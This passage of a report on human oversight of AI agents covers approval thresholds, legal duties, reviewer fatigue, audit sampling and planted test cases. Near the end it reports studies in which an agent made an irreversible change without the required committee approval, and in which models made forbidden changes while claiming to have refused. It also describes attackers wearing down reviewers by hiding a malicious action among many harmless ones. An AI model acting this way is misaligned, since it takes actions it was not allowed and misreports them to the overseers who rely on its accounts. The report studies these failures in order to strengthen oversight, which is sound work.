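The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies are firm that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. They also recommend that companies classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, which is close to the expected-loss score. Their examples of actions that need approval are system resets, deletion of critical records and "network egress", or sending data out of the network.

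The agencies suggest requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and from both several agents and a person for actions with high stakes. Agents built on the same model may miss the same problems, so the check on moderate-stakes actions could be weaker than it sounds.

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, atypical behaviour, and actions that exceed limits set by users. User-set limits fit the Australian advice as long as users can only add to the company's rules. Tencent goes further and lets each user or organisation loosen the default settings for a low-risk project.

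Applying both lists literally would overwhelm the reviewers. IMDA counts sending communications and making payments as irreversible, and every email to a supplier is also network egress. If a fifth of the hypothetical firm's daily actions sent something outside, those actions alone would need 20,000 approvals a day and about 83 full-time reviewers. IMDA acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. Its categories are more useful as candidates to rank than as a list of actions that must all go to a person.

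Later Australian advice is similar. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended starting with lower-risk uses and requiring human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions". In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) went further for individuals, advising them to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to have a person review, approve and monitor what the agents do, which one person with one agent can perhaps manage.

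None of this guidance comes with a test of whether companies that follow it have fewer incidents. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes human oversight among its ten principles for managing agents, but acknowledges that the evidence behind them varies considerably in maturity.

Companies easily overlook what happens when the reviewer isn't there. IMDA's guidance recommends denying the action by default if human supervisors are unreachable or if an agent tries something that no approval policy covers. For the invoice agent, a large payment that comes up on a Saturday would wait until Monday. That could cost the manufacturer a late fee, which is usually much smaller than a payment to the wrong account.

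### Where the law requires a person

The law requires human involvement in some decisions, however low the score. The European Union's AI Act requires it for systems it classes as high-risk, with the main duties now due from December 2027. These systems generally include agents that screen job applicants or recommend whom to dismiss, because the Act lists employment among its high-risk areas. They probably don't include an ordinary invoice agent.

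Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias, overriding its output and stopping it. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article generally requires a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a list of suspects. Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. For other high-risk systems, a company can either approve individual decisions or supervise the system as a whole, as long as the oversight works.

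Nominal approval would probably not satisfy these articles. Suppose a manager receives 200 recommendations a day about job applicants and accepts each one within five seconds. She has the authority to refuse but hardly the time or information to use it, so it's hard to argue that she oversees the system effectively or has the support that Article 26 requires. Courts haven't had to decide such a case, because the duties don't apply yet. Privacy law offers a precedent, since the GDPR restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2018 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities concluded that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

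California's 2026 law on firing is narrower and applies only to employers that leave the decision to AI alone. Such a rule encourages the kind of approval that the European authorities rejected, since a manager who clicks "approve" has, on paper, taken part. An earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025, tried to prevent this by requiring a person to review the output and gather other relevant information when an employer relied mainly on software to dismiss someone. An employer that takes these steps anyway can much more easily show that a person made the decision.

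X0PA, which sells recruitment agents, keeps recruiters and hiring managers in charge of shortlisting and final selection, according to IMDA. The company shows them the reasons for each ranking and trains them to recognize where the agent tends to make mistakes, for example with unusual career paths. This is closer to what Article 26 requires than an approval button would be, although the case study doesn't include how often recruiters disagree with the agent.

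Legal duties may also require review by people outside the security team. Microsoft's agent for personnel and IT questions needed an additional review by European works councils, which represent employees, because it can access sensitive personal information. A score based on the company's own losses would be unlikely to trigger that review.

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals, and how long they take, to find out whether approvals have become a formality. A low rejection rate proves little by itself. But if a manager's log shows 200 approvals in under 17 minutes and no refusals all year, the log could be strong evidence that she wasn't really reviewing the proposals, even though her employer keeps it to prove that a person was involved.

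## How many actions to send to people, and how to check the rest

The manager who approved 200 actions in under 17 minutes may be careless, but her company also chose to send her that many. Companies usually control the number by setting a risk threshold. The automated reviewer scores each action's risk, actions above the threshold go to a person, and the rest run without human review. Lowering the threshold means that a person sees more of the dangerous actions but has less attention for each action.

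### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Suppose a review costs €2 of a person's time and a missed dangerous action costs €10,000 on average. By the earlier formula for the value of a review, escalating an action is worthwhile when:

chance that it is dangerous × chance that the reviewer stops it × €10,000 > €2

The right threshold for escalating an action depends on how often the reviewer catches dangerous actions, as well as on the action itself. If she never missed one, the break-even point would be a 1 in 5,000 chance of harm, so the firm should escalate even an action that is 99.9% likely to be harmless. If she stops only one dangerous action in five, the break-even point rises to 1 in 1,000.

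However, a risk score isn't a probability. Actions that score 80 out of 100 might be dangerous half the time or one time in a thousand. The company can find out the actual rate only by checking past actions with that score.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested an automated reviewer on 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately difficult. Some were dangerous commands in disguise, while others looked alarming but were harmless. Turan, an independent researcher, labelled 42 actions safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and assigned these costs:

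| Label | Cost of allowing it | Cost of escalating it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Block | 50 | 1 |

Escalating all 125 actions gives a penalty of 73 points. Allowing one of the 31 worst actions adds 49 points, more than the 42 points the software could avoid by never escalating a safe action. To do better than escalating everything, the software would have to score some safe actions lower than all 31 of the worst. The default model couldn't do this, so its penalty was lowest when it escalated almost everything. A stronger model could safely allow a few actions.

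This result depends heavily on the test set, in which two-thirds of the actions needed approval or blocking. At the hypothetical firm, only about ten of 100,000 daily actions are dangerous. Under the same scoring, escalating everything would add 100,000 penalty points a day, while allowing everything would add at most 500. Even if each miss cost €10,000, the firm would spend €200,000 a day on reviews to prevent at most €100,000 of losses. The high cost of a miss justifies a low threshold for escalation, but not sending every action to a person when so few are dangerous.

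### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan then added a simulated reviewer who gets tired. Her reliability, the chance that she stops a dangerous action, follows this formula:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity))

With a capacity of 25, she stops every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews. After that, her reliability falls by two percentage points with each review. It reaches 50% at the 50th review and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

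A dangerous action can get through because the software allowed it or because the tired reviewer approved it. Escalating more actions reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second, so the best threshold lies somewhere in between:

| Capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
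| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For a capacity of 25, the best threshold sends 80 of the 125 actions to the reviewer. About 35 of the 83 dangerous actions (including the 52 that only needed approval) get through, compared with about 47 when she reviews everything. Leaving out the 45 lowest-scoring actions moves the others forward in the queue, where she is more alert. The software wrongly allows some of those 45, but she catches enough additional dangerous actions among the other 80 to more than make up for this.

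Turan's simulation involved no people and assumed fatigue rather than measuring it. Its main result follows from the shape of the formula, as the paper acknowledges. The formula assumes the reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session. It also leaves out breaks and overnight recovery. The general argument for not sending low-risk requests to reviewers seems sound if fatigue is strong, but a company shouldn't adopt 64% as a target.

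The order of the requests matters too. If the dangerous actions had been spread evenly through the list, the formula predicts that about 52% of them would get through under full escalation. The reported 57% suggests that they came somewhat later than average. If the reviewer saw all 83 dangerous actions first, only about 37% would get through. No real software can sort actions that well, but when requests can wait until morning, showing reviewers the riskiest ones first, while the reviewers are fresh, could help as much as raising the threshold.

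An attacker can exploit the same fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a cautious policy that escalated 88% of routine actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success when it was hidden among 50 harmless actions. Under a policy that escalated 26% of routine actions, the attacker's chance stayed at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions. With 250, both policies failed equally often.

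Reviewers also need to agree on what counts as risky. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several reviewers. It is 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Turan reports a kappa of 0.52, or moderate agreement, but the three reviewers were personas played by a language model. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled 45 safe. The personas were meant to differ in their tolerance of risk, so the kappa doesn't measure how much a company's own staff would disagree. A company could measure that by having several reviewers judge the same 100 past requests, and then write down how to handle the disputed ones.

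### Limits on a reviewer's load

Reid and colleagues recommend that a company set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by risk level and time period. If the load exceeds it, the system must slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or bring in more reviewers. They don't suggest a number, so each company has to find its own.

Suppose the hypothetical firm finds that its reviewers catch far fewer test cases after each has done 150 reviews in a day. Its three reviewers can then handle 450 of the 1,000 daily escalations. The firm needs seven reviewers to handle them all, or it has to pause the agents responsible for the other 550. The limit makes a shortage of reviewers easier to notice, because managers will complain about paused agents, but nobody complains when a reviewer starts to skim.

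The framework also lists signs of overload, including the age of the queue, the time per decision and the override rate, which is how often a reviewer rejects or changes what the agent proposed. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a similar set, including whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. None of these signs is conclusive by itself:

| Measure | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
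|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest request | It rises from week to week | One batch of agents started at the same hour |
| Time per decision | It falls while the approval rate stays the same | The requests got simpler |
| Override rate | It falls during a shift or over several months | The agent improved |
| Requests for more information | They don't increase for riskier actions | The screen already shows the relevant facts |
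| Planted errors caught | The share falls late in the day | The later test cases were harder |

A company can separate some of these explanations by looking at the measures together. If the override rate and the time per decision both fall but reviewers still catch the planted errors, the agent has probably improved. If reviewers also catch fewer planted errors, the company should send them fewer actions to review.

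*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal version of such limits. Each agent would have a permitted rate of escalation, and too many requests would either narrow what the agent may do or require a second approver. Narrowing the agent's scope seems the better response to overload, because a second approver doubles the work when reviewers are already short of time. A second approver makes more sense against an attacker trying to wear one person down.

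All these measures call for some caution. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about people reviewing an AI's suggestions also apply to people reviewing an agent's actions.

### Sampling the actions nobody inspected

If the firm escalates 1% of its actions, 99,000 a day run without a person seeing them. It can check a random sample of these afterwards, but it needs to know how large the sample should be.

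Suppose a fraction *p* of the actions have a certain fault. The chance that one randomly chosen action is free of it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* such actions are all free of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, this must be no more than 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*). The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the sample must contain about 3/*p* actions:

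| Frequency of the fault | Actions to check | Reviewer-days at 240 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 1.25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 12.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 125 |

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) uses the exact formula to plan an audit of AI research agents. The formula gives 90 runs for a 99% chance of seeing something that happens in 5% of runs, and the researchers planned 96.

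By the same calculation, if *n* checks find no fault, the company can be 95% confident that the fault's frequency is below about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report a series of operations without a complication. If the firm made 3,000 checks and found no fault, there could still be about 99 faults a day among the unreviewed actions.

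A reviewer who spends one hour a day on samples can check 30 actions, so checking 3,000 takes her 100 working days. In that time, a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 actions could occur almost 10,000 times. If she recognizes the fault only half the times she sees it, the firm needs 6,000 checks.

Measuring how common a fault is takes far more checks than finding one example. If a fault affects 1% of cases, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one example. *How many to sample?*, a statistical guide to monitoring animal welfare, calculates that it takes 29,799 checks to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1.1%.

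The firm also learns little about any single agent from a clean company-wide sample. If it spreads 3,000 checks over 2,000 agents, each agent gets one or two. To rule out a 1-in-1,000 fault in the invoice agent with 95% confidence, the firm would have to check 3,000 of that agent's actions. At 50 actions a day, the agent takes 60 days to perform that many.

The same problem affects tests before deployment. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models repeatedly on 20 business tasks in a simulated company. In one task, the agent had to wait for a committee's approval before making an irreversible change. Claude Opus 4.6 broke this rule in five of 32 runs, so a single test would have missed the violation 84% of the time. By the sample-size formula, a company would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation.

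Khurdi also found one family of models that made the forbidden change while stating that it had refused. Anyone who read only the transcript would have judged those runs safe. Khurdi detected the damage by comparing the database before and after each run. A company that samples its agents' work should likewise check the affected records as well as the transcripts.

### Checking risky groups more often

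Random sampling is inefficient when faults are concentrated in a few places. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 unreviewed actions, and half of all cases come from the riskiest 5% of those actions. The fault then occurs once in 1,000 actions in that group, so a reviewer who checks about 3,000 of them is as likely to find it as one who checks 30,000 from across the whole firm.

The firm shouldn't spend all its checks on the risky group, because its idea of what is risky may be wrong. This table compares three ways to use 3,000 checks:

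| Checks in the risky 5% | Checks in the other 95% | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2,850 | 26% |
| 2,400 | 600 | 91% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 95% |

The second option gives up only four percentage points and still checks some of the other actions. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of trained game-playing systems, uses a similar design. It ranks 2,000 situations by a measure of uncertainty and checks seven in each of seven bands. This covers 70% of the top band but only 0.7% of the bottom half.

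The company needs to correct a sample like this for each group's share of actions before using it to estimate an overall fault rate. Suppose the risky group makes up 5% of actions, and 2,400 checks there find three faults while 600 checks elsewhere find none. The risky group's faults then contribute about 1 in 16,000 to the overall rate, whereas dividing three by all 3,000 checks would give 1 in 1,000. The 600 clean checks don't establish that the other actions are safe, because they are still compatible with a fault rate of up to 1 in 200 in that group.

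People can also use samples to correct an automated reviewer's estimates. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulation in which people labelled a random 12% of the agents' runs, and the researchers used these labels to correct an automated judge's verdicts on all the runs. The estimates were off by about two percentage points on average, compared with 19 points when the researchers relied on 600 labels from a separate calibration set. A two-point error is small enough for an agent that fails one task in ten, but too large for a 1-in-1,000 danger, because it is 20 times the danger's frequency.

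The same reviewers handle escalations and check sampled actions, but the sampled actions can wait. A team needs spare capacity for bursts of approval requests. It can use that capacity to check samples in quiet periods, as long as this work counts towards its load limit and doesn't replace breaks.

### Planted test cases

A company can check a random sample of the actions its automated reviewer approved to find any that should have been blocked. It can test its human reviewers by giving them some requests whose correct answer it already knows.

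Airports have tested security officers for years with threat image projection. The software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the officer notices it. The officer gets immediate feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide. At many airports, EU rules require an officer who finds too few of these images to take extra training and pass a test before returning to the job.

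*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a European airport where officers found 88% of the planted images. For the study, 51 officers rated 600 such images and considered 34% of them unrealistic. Some objects seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, for example, or lay where no terrorist would hide them. Unrealistic images should be easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates how well officers would detect real threats. The scores are more useful for comparing officers, because those who find more planted images also tend to score higher on a separate certification test.

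A company should therefore base its test cases on real requests. For example, it could take last month's request to pay a supplier and change one digit of the bank account number. Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying near misses from the company's own history. Someone with plenty of time first works out the correct answer for each near miss, and the company then measures how many its reviewers catch under their normal load. The system must never carry out a planted request, even if the reviewer approves it.

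Detection rates can mislead a company that measures nothing else. An officer who called every bag dangerous would find every planted gun. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* distinguishes four outcomes: threats that an officer catches, threats she misses, harmless bags she flags and harmless bags she clears. A company should also plant some unusual but legitimate requests and count how many its reviewers wrongly refuse.

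If the firm plants ten requests a day, each of its three reviewers would see about 67 in 20 working days. If one of them catches 47 of hers (70%), her true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 80%. That range is too wide to rank her against a colleague who scored 75%. The firm would learn more by combining all 200 results and comparing the first hour of the day with the last.

Planted cases might also keep reviewers more alert by making dangerous requests less rare, but ten a day are mainly useful for measurement. Ten in 1,000 would raise the share of dangerous requests to only about 1%, still low enough for people to miss many of them, as in the experiment with cluttered images. To reach 10%, the firm would have to plant about 110 cases a day, which would take nearly four hours to review.

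Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a test case should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. A break seems reasonable after one miss, since everyone misses something occasionally, but retraining should depend on a pattern of misses. If most reviewers miss the same case, the cause is more likely to be the approval prompt than any one reviewer's inattention.

### What a missed action should change

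Test results are useful only if somebody acts on them. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the country's airport screening agency used results from tests with planted images to identify officers who needed training, replace images that were too easy, and reassess those that officers often missed. But nearly 14% of airports submitted no results in 2013, and the agency had not analysed national trends to improve its training or procedures. If officers across the country kept missing the same kind of object, each airport could retrain its own staff without anyone noticing the common cause.

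For the hypothetical firm, suppose a sample of 3,000 unreviewed actions contains one email in which an agent promised a supplier money that the firm didn't owe. One case in 3,000 suggests about 33 a day among the 99,000 unreviewed actions, although the true number could be anywhere from one to about 180. The firm should respond in this order:

1. Search the logs for similar emails and correct any promises that suppliers may still rely on.
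2. Find out whether a rule allowed the email or the automated reviewer gave it too low a score.
3. Try out possible fixes on last month's actions and count how many extra escalations each would cause.
4. Draw a new sample after the change, because earlier results describe the old settings.

The third step often determines whether to add a new rule or lower the threshold. Suppose requiring approval for any email that promises payment would add 60 reviews a day, or two hours of work. Lowering the general threshold far enough to catch the same email might add 4,000 reviews a day, which would occupy nearly 17 people. The rule is clearly better in this case. A lower threshold makes more sense if the sample contains several unrelated kinds of dangerous action that all scored just below the current threshold.

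A company can also use reviewers' decisions to find where it could escalate less. Turan proposes using the log of approvals and rejections to adjust thresholds, and having a model suggest new rules that the company tests before using. If reviewers always approve a certain kind of request, it may not need their attention. But tired reviewers may also approve everything, so before escalating fewer of these requests, the company should carefully recheck some of the approvals and see how many planted cases the same reviewers caught.

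The firm should also consider how much harm a single miss would do. Suppose a kind of action occurs 200 times a day and 3,000 careful checks have found nothing wrong. A fault could still occur once every five days. The firm can stop asking for approval if each fault is a wrong payment draft, but not if each one sets up a false supplier.
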